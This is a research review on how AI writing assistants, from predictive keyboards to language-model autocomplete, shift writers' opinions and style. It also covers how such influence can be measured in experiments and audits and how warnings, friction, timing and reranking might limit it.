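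The same Reuters report explains why Smart Compose never suggested "him" or "her". In January 2018, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and got the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several ways to correct the bias but found none reliable, so it banned gendered pronouns. The ban affected under 1% of suggestions. It was already in place when Smart Compose launched that May, according to a Google statement reported by Mashable, though some accounts describe Google as removing pronouns from the product. Google extended the ban to Smart Reply. The company had also barred slurs, tragic events and its business rivals from its predictive tools.

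A ban on "him" is probably harmless, and most people would welcome one on slurs. The ban on rivals is more worrying because it serves the company and users would be unlikely to notice it. These rules show that a provider could decide what hundreds of millions of people would find easy to write, and hide that decision from them, even before chatbots had system prompts (hidden instructions).

### Choosing what to say about oneself

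Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, tested an assistant that falls between the older tools and the opinionated assistants. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to possible guests on a home-sharing website while the assistant completed their sentences. It ran on GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, and they had trained three versions, each on roughly a thousand sentences from real hosts' profiles. One version tended to suggest text about hobbies and interests, one about work and education, and one about hospitality. The researchers counted how many words each person wrote on each subject in the 192 usable texts.

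| Assistant's preferred subject | Words on interests | Words on work | Words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People with the work assistant wrote more than twice as much about their jobs as the others. The amount people wrote about hospitality changed least, which Poddar and colleagues attribute to the task, because someone addressing guests will write about guests anyway. The difference in words about interests remained after the researchers adjusted for how much suggested text people had accepted, so the suggestions may have given people ideas that they put in their own words. Bhat and colleagues later found the same pattern in essays about social media.

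One weakness of the study is that the two researchers who labelled the sentences knew which assistant each person had used. Another is that no group wrote without an assistant, so the results show how much the versions differed but not which of them moved people away from what they would have written on their own. Adjusting for accepted words is also less reliable than random assignment. But the effect is large, and the assistant could influence whether people mentioned their own hobbies, even though they knew that subject better than anyone else.

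### What is new and what is not

Language models might differ from earlier writing tools in five ways. They can write text that makes an argument, they adapt to what the person has just written, a few models serve very many people, a hidden instruction can steer what they write, and their text is fluent enough to pass as the writer's own.

| Tool | Carries an argument | Adapts to the writer | Few systems, many users | Hidden steering | Passes as the writer's own |
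|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | No | One word at a time | Yes | Choice of word list | Yes, for single words |
| Grammar checker | No | One sentence at a time | Yes | Choice of rules | Yes, for small edits |
| Predictive keyboard | A verdict in a few words | Recent words | Yes | Yes, with special software | Mostly, but often generic |
| Ready-made replies | Yes or no, without reasons | Reads the incoming message | Yes | Vetted list, added refusals | Mostly |
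| Language-model assistant | Yes, with reasons | Whole draft | Yes | A sentence or two of instructions | Yes, for whole paragraphs |
| Verdict on language models | New | Stronger | Old | Stronger | Stronger |

Only the ability to suggest arguments can fairly be called new, and earlier tools could do a little of this. The 2018 keyboard could offer a phrase such as "prices are very reasonable," which is a reason to like a restaurant. But a keyboard that is trained only on reviews and predicts from four words cannot explain why the death penalty might violate the constitution. Designers also had a reason to keep suggestions short. As Jakesch and colleagues point out, reading and choosing a long suggestion could take more time than typing the words. That reasoning holds if the writer already knows what she wants to say. A 24-word suggestion may be worth reading if it also saves her the work of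 thinking of a reason.

This difference could explain a conflict between the experiments. Hohenstein and colleagues found that smart replies changed the tone of a conversation only when people sent them. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that in the 2026 study of biased autocomplete, attitudes moved even among people who saw the suggestions and used none. People sorted themselves into that group, so comparisons within it need caution. If the finding holds, it makes sense because a reader can reject a suggested sentence about the constitution and still remember the reason it gave, whereas "Sounds good!" gives no reason. But one team measured tone and the other measured attitudes, so the conflict may come from the measures instead of the tools.

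Both kinds of tool adapt to what the writer has typed, but language models use more of it. If the teacher types "After eleven years of teaching nine-year-olds, I think the test is", the 2018 keyboard would predict the next word from "think the test is" alone, while a language model would also use the eleven years. Better adaptation does not necessarily mean more influence, because a model that reads the whole draft also picks up the writer's own view. This is why Jakesch and colleagues needed their second hidden instruction. Their assistant expressed its assigned opinion less often when it completed a participant's sentence than when it wrote a whole one. The 2018 keyboard also stayed closer to the reviewer's own sentiment in the middle of a sentence. With both tools, suggestions had the most room to slant the text at the start of a sentence.

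Large numbers of people were using the same few tools long before 2022. Word's suggestions reached newspapers around the world, and in 2018 Gmail alone had more users than OpenAI has reported for all its products in 2026. The older systems also offered more uniform text. In a day, Smart Reply handled hundreds of millions of messages but offered only about 12,900 different sentences, whereas a language model can write a new sentence for each user, even if all of those sentences share a tone. Wide use amplifies whatever effect a tool has, but correcting a misspelling does not influence politics, even when it happens a billion times. Naaman's worry about elections, described to Science News, combines wide use with the newer ability to influence opinions, as do simulations in which biased edits spread through social networks.

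Steering a writing assistant's suggestions now takes much less work. The 2018 team had to build a classifier and rerank 400 phrases at every step, and Poddar and colleagues needed a labelled collection of profiles for each subject. When Jakesch and colleagues retrained a model to express an opinion, it did so inconsistently, and two short written instructions worked better. A company can now change an assistant's stance on any subject in an afternoon, or give different users different stances, without collecting any data. Easier steering can also do good. Google's only dependable remedy for the investor problem in 2018 was to suggest no pronoun. In the University of Chicago experiment, suggestions that described a woman as analytical largely closed a gap in the salaries evaluators offered. The researchers attribute this to the words the evaluators chose, not to any attempt to persuade them.

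Single suggested words have always passed as the writer's own, as the reviewer's "trustiness" shows. Longer suggestions from older tools were easier to spot. Participants in the 2018 experiment complained that the phrases were generic or hard to fit in, and one wrote that "at times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing". Few people who wrote with biased language models noticed such guidance. This may be partly because a model that follows the draft can imitate its tone, and partly because a fluent paragraph doesn't show where the writer's text ends and the software's begins.

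### The comparison nobody has made

The experiments compared here used different tasks (reviews, captions, profiles and essays), writers, subjects and measures, so a larger effect in one of them could come from the task. None of them gave people the same task with an older tool and with a language model. The closest is Arnold (2020), a dissertation that grew out of the keyboard work, which found that phrase suggestions made writing more predictable than single-word suggestions did. That fits the idea that longer suggestions have more influence, but both tools were keyboards, and predictability is a measure of style, not opinions.

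A direct test could use the teacher's question about the yearly maths test. Researchers would randomly assign writers, all using the same screen, to get no suggestions, single words, phrases of about five words, or full sentences from a language model. All the suggestions would favour keeping the test. A fifth group would get full sentences that state the same opinion without a reason, such as "I believe the test should stay". The researchers would then record the opinion in each text, the writer's attitude and how much the texts differed from one another.

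If suggesting single words changed attitudes as much as suggesting sentences, latent persuasion would be an old effect that researchers had overlooked. People who stress the long history of writing tools would be right that the effect is not new, but that would be no reason for reassurance. If only sentences with reasons changed attitudes, the new element in language models would be the arguments they suggest. The test would need many participants because it has to detect differences between tools, not just between a tool and no tool. If sentences with reasons shifted attitudes by an effect size of 0.2 and phrases by 0.1, telling the two apart would take about 1,600 people in each group.

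## How to measure an assistant's influence

People disagree about writing assistants partly because researchers measure different things, such as the tone of messages in one experiment and survey answers in another. A test can settle such a dispute only if its designers decide in advance which change to look for, what to compare it with and whom to count.

### The outcome

Suppose the maker of an email program wants to know how its assistant affects people who write about the yearly maths test. In one experiment, the company can collect evidence on all four kinds of change by having raters judge the texts, surveying the writers, counting words across the texts, and asking strangers to describe each author.

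Collecting all four measures makes a false positive more likely, though. At the usual threshold, a test for an effect that doesn't exist comes out positive 5% of the time, so four independent tests produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Researchers guard against this by registering a main outcome and an analysis plan before they see the data, but even careful plans leave gaps. Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan, which also did not specify how to convert graded answers into yes or no. That choice can change the result. If 30% of people support a policy and 25% are unsure, support is 30% with the unsure people included and 40% without them.

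### The comparison

| Comparison group | What a difference from the slanted assistant would show |
|---|---|
| Writes without an assistant | The whole effect of the tool, including its arguments and interruptions |
| Uses the same assistant with no set slant | The effect of the slant |
| Reads the same arguments as fixed text, then writes alone | What the suggestions add to the arguments |
| Uses the same assistant on an unrelated subject | The effect of the content, beyond that of using such a tool at all |

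The only control group in Jakesch and colleagues' study wrote without an assistant, which suited their aim of finding out how much influence was possible. To measure the influence of an ordinary product, researchers would compare people who write with an assistant that has no set slant to people who write without one. Such an assistant may still favour one side because of its training, so they would also need to check its suggestions for bias.

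The least common comparison group is one that writes about an unrelated subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people spent six or seven minutes co-writing with an AI tool about science funding or satellite cybersecurity. Another group used the same interface to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. Because both groups typed with a machine, the novelty of doing so can't explain a difference in their views on policy.

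People in a group without an assistant may use one in another window. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, cite an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers use language models for text tasks, and they dropped 7 of their 54 participants for using outside tools. If 40% of a control group secretly used a chatbot with the same slant and effect, a true gap of ten points would shrink to six. Dropping these participants can also bias the comparison if one group has more of them. Blocking pasted text for everyone treats the groups alike.

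### Opinions before and after

To claim that an assistant changed users' beliefs, researchers have to ask for opinions well before the task and again weeks after it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked well before the task in their second experiment, but did not ask again weeks later.

Questions on unrelated subjects, such as parking fees and library hours, help to hide the study's purpose and to check whether the groups were comparable. An assistant that favours the test shouldn't change anyone's view of parking fees, so if the assisted group differs there too, the groups were probably unequal from the start. Röttger and colleagues included an off-topic paragraph in their persuasion experiment for a similar reason, to measure how much people's ratings change just because they give them twice.

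### Who judges the texts

Raters should not know which group a text came from, or they may find a slant because they expect one. Several raters should also judge some of the same texts, so that researchers can measure how often they agree. In the 2023 experiment, two raters gave a sentence the same label 84% of the time. If they had guessed at random, using each label as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 34% of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the raters' improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.84 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.76.

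Raters also need enough text to judge an opinion. Jakesch and colleagues had raters label single sentences, which gives many data points but removes the context. "Some people say the test motivates children" looks like praise for the test, even if the next sentence calls those people wrong. Labelling whole posts avoids this problem, but a post that is half for and half against gets only one score.

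### Counting everyone assigned

Comparing only the people who accepted suggestions with the control group can show an effect where none exists. Suppose half of the control group favours the maths test, and so do 50 of the 100 people given an assistant slanted towards it, which in this example has no influence. People more readily accept suggestions they agree with, so 42 of the 50 supporters accept at least one, but only 28 of the 50 opponents do. Among the 70 who accepted a suggestion, 60% favour the test, so the assistant seems to have raised support by ten points. Among the other 30, support is 27%, so the assistant seems to have lowered it. Comparing all 100 with the control group correctly shows no change.

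A questionnaire can introduce the same error. In the 2025 study *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, only people who had noticed and read the AI summary answered questions about its usefulness and their trust in it. They made up 72 to 78% of each group, and the researchers acknowledge that the exclusions may not have been random.

People who leave an experiment early cause a similar problem. If six of the 50 opponents in the example gave up because the suggestions annoyed them, support among those who stayed would rise from 50% to 53%. Researchers can test how much this matters by filling in the missing answers in the way least favorable to their conclusion. *Same Change, Different Meaning*, an experiment on language models as judges, is missing 36 of its 960 answers, and no way of filling them in reverses any of its results.

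A company may still want to know the effect on those who used the tool. Wiles and Horton (2024, *More, but Worse*) ran an experiment on a large online job market, offering new employers a first draft of their job advertisement written by a language model. About 75% accepted, and the offer raised the share of employers who posted a job by six percentage points. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, the effect on those who accepted was 6/0.75, or eight percentage points. This calculation doesn't work for inline suggestions, because people have usually read a suggestion before they reject it, and it may still influence them.

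### How many people

The difference between two group averages varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations when each group has n people. The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% threshold. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. If d is the true difference in standard deviations, then d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so a study needs about 15.7/d² people per group. *The As-If Machine* aimed for 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23, close to the 297 this rule gives.

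Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions reduces the number of people a study needs. If earlier and later opinions have a correlation of r, the earlier ones predict a share r² of the variation in the later ones, leaving only 1 − r² as noise. With r = 0.8, 36% of the variation remains, so the number needed falls from 392 to 141.

| Effect size (d) | No earlier answer | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
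|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 294 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,177 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |

These savings require a statistical adjustment for the earlier answer. Subtracting it from the later answer instead requires 157 people rather than 141 when the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, and is worse than ignoring the earlier answer when the correlation is below 0.5. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier opinion measures, which together usually predict the later answer better than one does.

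Jakesch and colleagues chose their sample size from pilot studies. With about 500 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. If an ordinary assistant's effect were 0.05, detecting it in a simple comparison with no assistant would take about 12,560 people, three times as many as took part in the 2023 and 2026 experiments together. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. With 200 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, as large as the effect Jakesch and colleagues found.

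Comparing an assistant that favours the test with one that opposes it requires fewer participants. If each moves opinions by 0.2 in opposite directions, the groups differ by 0.4, and 98 people per group are enough. The comparison cannot show whether both assistants moved people or only one did.

Detecting a change in variety requires a separate sample-size calculation. If scores follow a bell curve, it takes about 31.4/(ln R)² people per group, where R is the new variance divided by the old. Detecting a 21% fall in variance, the smallest in the range Sourati and colleagues report, would take about 565 people per group, and a 10% fall about 2,800. A study that rewrites the same texts, as theirs did, needs a smaller sample because each text is compared with its own original.

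### Audits without participants

In an audit, researchers test the assistant without participants. They collect human-written texts, half for a proposition and half against it, have the assistant rewrite them, and score the stance of both versions, for example from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). The set has to be balanced because an assistant that softens every opinion can look like it takes sides in an unbalanced one. An audit can't show whether anyone changes their mind, but it is easy to repeat for each new model and for many subjects.

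| | Texts against | Texts in favour | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| After a softening assistant | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| After an assistant that favours the proposition | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

If all the texts were against, the two assistants would look identical. With eight texts against and two in favour, the softening assistant would seem to push opinion by 0.06. With equal numbers on each side, its average change is zero, although it changed every text by 0.10. An audit should therefore report the spread of the changes and the results for each side, as well as the average.

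*CLEAR* (2025) gives an example of a misleading average. After Llama 3.1 rewrote a collection of arguments, the mean change in sentiment, as a percentage of each original score, was +629%, while the median was −15%. The researchers conclude that positive changes were rare but strong. Much of the gap may come from dividing by small original scores, since a text that goes from 0.01 to 0.11 has risen by 1,000%. The average sentiment itself fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%.

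Audits also need a human baseline, because all editing changes a text. Abdulhai and colleagues used the students' own second drafts. On a measure of how far word frequencies had moved, where 0 means no change, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the models tested, and its revisions averaged 0.476. Without the students' drafts, a reader might have attributed all of that change to the model's influence.

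### Errors when a model does the scoring

Audits can produce thousands of texts, so researchers often have another language model score them. The scorer's mistakes cancel out if they are the same before and after the assistant's rewrite, but not if they depend on wording, which the assistant changes. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that models' judgments of political statements shift even after edits that keep the meaning. If a scorer rates smooth prose 0.03 more favourable than rough prose, an assistant that only smooths prose will seem to shift opinion by 0.03.

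A scorer can also miss a real change. *Same Change, Different Meaning* planted one altered claim in each of 80 passages, such as changing "some streams" to "all streams", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. The models saw each altered sentence twice, once in the original passage and once after one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything around it. They wrongly approved the altered claim 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the reworded version. One model rejected a change from "often" to "always" on its own but approved it inside a rewrite, calling it minor.

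A checklist of things to compare, such as negation and frequency, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Even with the checklist, one model approved 19 of the 80 altered passages, and another rejected 8 of 77 texts whose only change was a heading. Human raters are still necessary, and they should label a random sample of the rewrites as well as the originals. Using a scorer from a different developer also helps. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the stance of essays that people had written with GPT-4o mini, and two related models may classify the same positions as neutral.

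### Tests in live products

A company can measure its assistant's influence by randomly withholding suggestions from some users. It should randomize by user rather than by message, because a suggestion in one email may affect the next one. If colleagues read each other's texts, it should randomize by workplace.

Researchers have published a few such tests, but none appears to have measured users' opinions. Wiles and Horton's experiment covered 181,962 employers. Their later summary, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), reports that employers offered AI writing help were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but made no more hires overall. Their posts were also more generic. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million people, in which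 those who got help with their résumés were 8% more likely to find work.

Researchers who can't control who gets a writing tool have to look for cases where some people happened to get it earlier than others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied a drafting tool that Change.org released in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. The researchers measured how much petitions changed in the first three countries and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. They estimated that the tool added 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, but the share of petitions that attracted a comment did not improve. The method assumes that petitions in all four countries would have kept changing in parallel without the tool, as they had before the launch.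 Change.org had also run its own test for 26 weeks, but the researchers had to leave that period out because they couldn't see which users had the tool.

Opinions are harder to test this way because most messages don't concern disputed subjects. If 3% of users write about a disputed subject in a given month and the assistant moves their attitudes by 0.2, the average effect over all users is 0.006. Detecting that would take about 436,000 survey respondents per group. A company could instead assign people to groups when they begin writing about the subject, before any suggestion appears. The same rule would select people for both groups, so the comparison would stay random, and 392 people per group would again be enough.

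The software should log every suggestion it shows, how long it stays on the screen, what the writer does with it and what they type next. For the group that sees no suggestions, it can still generate them but keep them hidden, as Wiles and Horton did with their drafts. Comparing each group's texts with the suggestions would then show how much of the resemblance occurs even when writers don't see them.

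Writing logs are intrusive because they include sentences the writer deleted, and some reveal political opinions. Jakesch and colleagues had a research assistant screen their data and remove sensitive records before publication, which is feasible for 1,506 posts but not for millions of emails. A company could score texts on the user's own device and collect only the totals, but then nobody could check the scores for mistakes. Volunteers could let human raters read their full texts, though people who agree to that may differ from other users.

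### Common errors

Accepted words are the easiest to count, and companies already have the figures, but they are a poor measure of influence. Someone who accepts "get back to you by Friday" may have been about to type it, and someone who rejects a suggestion about addiction may still go on to write about addiction. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, job posts had an average overlap with the model's draft of 0.65 when employers could see the draft and 0.30 when they could not, where 1 means identical.

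Even the difference of 0.35 may exaggerate the influence. Employers who accepted the offer described the job in a sentence or two, which the model used to write the draft. The hidden drafts came only from details such as the job title and budget, so they contained less of the employer's own wording. Welzel and Vincent avoided this problem by comparing all answers to a task with the same fixed AI text, whether or not the writer had seen it. They argue that no single measure is enough, because a writer can borrow the wording, the structure or the tone.

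Testing only slanted assistants is a poor way to learn what ordinary products do, because those products' suggestions may lean less, or in different directions on different subjects.

People's writing can become less varied even if their beliefs stay the same. On Change.org, the average similarity between petitions rose by 23% once people had the drafting tool. Two parents who want safer crossings outside different schools may now use nearly the same words without having changed their minds about the crossings.

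## Ways to limit the influence and how well they work

The easiest way to limit an assistant's influence would be to tell people about it. Designers can also change how suggestions appear, developers can change which text a model offers, and governments can set rules for both. Few experiments on these measures asked writers for their opinions afterwards, so a measure can look successful because people accepted fewer bad suggestions or felt more like authors, even though its effect on their beliefs is unknown.

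### Warnings

Dolan reports that telling people the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their attitudes in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Some participants were told before the task and others just after it. The researchers had good reason to expect these messages to help, because few people in their first experiment had noticed the slant and similar messages had worked against misinformation.

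This result is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If the shift without a warning was about 0.2 standard deviations, as in the 2023 study, detecting that a warning halved it would take about 565 people per group, even after adjusting for earlier opinions. The whole experiment had 1,097 participants, split among several groups.

Still, a warning might fail. Suppose the teacher knows her assistant favours the yearly maths test, and it suggests writing that the test shows which schools need more help. She thinks that is true, so knowing about the slant gives her no reason to reject the sentence. The slant is in the points the assistant didn't suggest, which she can't see.

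Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. Röttger and colleagues tested something close to this with 669 new writers, who followed the procedure of the main study. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. One group read that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, the two effects earlier participants had disliked most. Another read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, a third read all four statements, and a control group saw no message. The control group edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the messages changed either figure significantly.

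The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people approve text that distorts their views. But with about 170 people per group and three paragraphs each, the test could easily have missed a four-point rise in the editing rate. The messages were also general, so a writer who reads that AI "tends to" exaggerate still has to judge whether a particular paragraph exaggerates her opinion, and she can't read it as a stranger would.

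Software could try to make that judgement for her. Röttger and colleagues later trained a model to predict where readers would place a writer's opinion on a 100-point scale. Its predictions were off by 6.15 points on average, nearly as much as the typical exaggeration of 7.4 points in paragraphs drafted from bullet points. A warning based on these predictions would often be wrong about an individual paragraph.

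Warnings reduced a chatbot's influence in at least one experiment, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In a three-round conversation, ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of its politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less, and they wrote and argued more. A message about bias in general, which did not name a party, had significantly less effect.

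People who distrusted the chatbot could argue against its claims, but autocomplete offers half a sentence that the writer may well agree with, so a warned user has much less to resist. The chatbot experiment also shows a drawback of warnings. The people who resisted were holding on to beliefs that economists consider mistaken, so distrust can lead people to reject good information as well as bad.

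### Asking for a reason

Friction is a deliberate extra step before a user can accept a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested one such step in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then offered each student eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four flawed, as the researchers had instructed. The four flaws were an invented theory, irrelevant data, a misinterpretation of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

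Students were randomly assigned either to just accept or reject each suggestion (65 students) or to also write a brief reason for each decision (64 students).

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time taken by students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
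| Median time taken by the others | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons for their decisions accepted sound suggestions 45 percentage points more often than flawed ones, compared with 16 points for students who only had to decide. Fewer students accepted every suggestion when they had to give reasons, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.068). Making students decide on each suggestion separately seems to achieve little by itself. In a further group of 62 students who could accept all eight suggestions with a single choice, 32% did so, about the same share as among those who had to decide one by one.

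Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of spending more time. Asking for a reason might also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, although students who took it that way should have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding". Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it.

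This last result shows a limit on what the method can do about opinions. The students often judged suggestions by whether they fitted their argument, much as the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed judged them by whether they agreed with them. A slanted suggestion is rarely as faulty as an invented theory. It may be accurate and relevant, and students who gave reasons accepted accurate, relevant suggestions as often as before.

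Nobody seems to have tested whether asking writers to explain why they accepted a suggestion protects their beliefs, and it could do the opposite. Janis thought that people convince themselves by thinking up arguments. If the teacher has to explain why she accepted a sentence in favour of the maths test, she produces another argument for the test in her own words. Asking her for the best reason against each suggestion might work better. An experiment could compare the two questions by having people write with a slanted assistant and surveying their opinions some weeks later.

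Welzel and Vincent cite earlier research in which extra steps reduced people's reliance on AI but also made the software less usable and less satisfying. Few people would write eight justifications for an email. Welzel and Vincent's own editor takes less effort to use, since it shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's. The researchers say it may make people more aware of what they reuse, but they tried it with four students in a think-aloud study, which is too few to show whether it changes what anyone writes.

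### When and where suggestions appear

If assistants redirect people before they have worked out their own ideas, one remedy is to let people think first. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to list reasons for a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to enter at least three ideas of their own first.

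People who had to wait wrote lists that overlapped less with the model's ideas (0.65 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.90 for the rest, an effect size of 0.75). They also felt more strongly that the result was theirs (5.0 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.0). They spent about two minutes longer on the task. They listed more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), but that difference was not quite significant, and their ideas were no more varied.

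The design explains some of the lower overlap, because people who had to wait already had three ideas that could not have come from the model. But a delay would help in the same way in practice. The teacher would write down her reasons for dropping the maths test before the assistant could bring up reasons to keep it, so she would be less likely to forget her own. The experiment doesn't show whether a delay protects opinions, because everyone in it argued for a claim that the researchers had chosen.

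Another idea is to show suggestions only when the writer asks for them. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor in which a writer clicks a button to get one suggested sentence in grey. They had 176 people write an email without AI, and a project proposal and a cover letter with it. People felt less ownership of the assisted texts, by 1.0 point on a 7-point scale for the proposal and 0.85 for the letter. The model wrote about 30% of the assisted text, nearly the same as in the 2023 experiment on social media, where suggestions appeared unasked.

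The tasks in the two studies were very different, so this only suggests that having to press a button for suggestions makes little difference to how much suggested text people accept. Zhang and colleagues recommend offering suggestions on request but did not test them against automatic ones. Their comparison of assisted and unassisted writing is also imperfect, because people may feel differently about a partnership email and a cover letter with or without help.

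*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports no decline in ownership when writers received unrequested help, although the researchers had expected one. They suggest that people find it easier to discard a suggestion when they have spent no effort asking for it. Requested and unrequested suggestions also appeared in the same place, so participants often couldn't tell them apart. Reactions varied widely. One participant liked help with phrasing but said that seeing unrequested ideas felt as if "my territory was invaded".

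The position of suggestions may matter more. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants mostly ignored suggestions to the right of the text, and said the placement made this easy. This fits a proposal by Bhat and colleagues to show suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is already clear, and to put ideas that could change a text's stance in a sidebar. Writers would then have to look for those ideas instead of seeing them at the cursor when they pause.

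Bhat and colleagues also propose offering several alternatives, with cues showing how each would change the text. They have not tested either proposal. Alternatives help only if they take different positions. An assistant that favours the maths test, for example, could offer three different defences of it. Smart Reply offered a way to refuse a meeting only because Google had added a rule for it.

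### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy for the loss of style. Half of their participants supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarised it in five characteristics, such as tone and formality, and the software added the summary to the model's instructions. These participants rated their ownership of the assisted texts 0.43 points higher, which offset roughly half of the drop that assistance had caused. The share of text they took from the model was also about five percentage points higher.

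Without a sample of the user's writing, the model often used stock phrases such as "innovative mindset". Matching people's styles might therefore keep their texts more distinct from one another, although the study did not measure this. The drawback is that users have to share a sample.

Matching an assistant's style to the writer's could increase its influence on opinions. If people infer what they think from what they have written, as Bem argued, a writer is more likely to mistake a slanted sentence for her own view when it is in her own style than when it is in corporate prose. The increase in accepted text with style matching also suggests a stronger influence. Researchers could test this by giving everyone an assistant with the same slant and matching its style to the writer for a randomly chosen half.

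### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce distortion before the writer saw any text, focusing on how AI paragraphs tend to make people's opinions seem more extreme. Each of 769 new writers gave bullet points on three propositions. They got an ordinary AI paragraph for one proposition, a paragraph from a model with extra instructions for another, and a paragraph that software had selected from several drafts for the third. A panel of 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs.

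In 113 words of extra instructions, the model was told that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should keep the writer's position. Readers still rated the resulting paragraphs 6.2 points more extreme than the writers' own, compared with 7.4 points for ordinary AI paragraphs. The 1.2-point reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The instructions may have failed because the model had only bullet points, which didn't show how strong the opinion would have seemed in the writer's own paragraph.

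The selection method, called reranking, estimates this missing information with two scoring models, both based on GPT-4.1 and trained on the readers' ratings from the main study. The paragraph scorer predicts where readers will place the writer of a given paragraph, from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The bullet-point scorer uses only the writer's bullet points to predict the rating for the paragraph they would have written alone, and this prediction is the target.

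The assistant then writes ten drafts, and the paragraph scorer rates each one. The software measures the strength of an opinion as its distance from 50, the middle of the scale. It takes the difference in strength between each draft and the target, then multiplies it by 0.688 if the draft is stronger and by 0.448 if it is weaker, because more writers had objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. The writer gets the draft with the smallest result.

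Suppose the proposition is that the state should keep the maths test, and the bullet-point scorer places the teacher at 30, 20 points from the middle.

| Draft | Predicted position | Strength | Difference from 20 | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 32 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 25 | 25 | +5 | 3.4 |
| C | 36 | 14 | −6 | 2.7 |

The software chooses draft C, although draft B is slightly closer to her position, because the weights favour moderation. The formula also has a gap, because a draft at 70 would support the test as strongly as the teacher opposes it, yet its strength of 20 would match the target exactly. A model that has her bullet points would seldom write such a draft, but rewriting models sometimes reverse a post's position, so a product would need a separate check for reversals.

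Reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the paragraph it selected to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for ordinary AI paragraphs.

The likely reason is that writing that seems extreme to readers also tends to seem clear and confident. "The test wastes six weeks of every year" sounds more extreme than "The test may take up more time than it should", but also clearer and more confident. Across the researchers' paragraphs, perceived extremity had a correlation of 0.60 with confidence, 0.52 with clarity and 0.28 with knowledge. Software that avoids extreme drafts will therefore tend to avoid clear and confident ones. Reranking shrank writers' gains from AI by 27.3% for confidence, 26.9% for clarity and 16.7% for knowledge. In general, the more closely an impression tracked extremity, the more reranking reduced the gain.

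Röttger and colleagues think this trade-off may be difficult to resolve fully, but there is probably some room for improvement. A correlation of 0.52 means that extremity accounts for only about 27% of the variation in clarity, so many paragraphs are clear without being extreme. The software scored drafts only on strength of opinion. It could instead choose the clearest draft among those within a few points of the target, though it might need to generate more drafts. Until somebody finds a way to reduce the distortion without making the text less clear, developers have little commercial reason to reduce it, because users prefer the distorted text.

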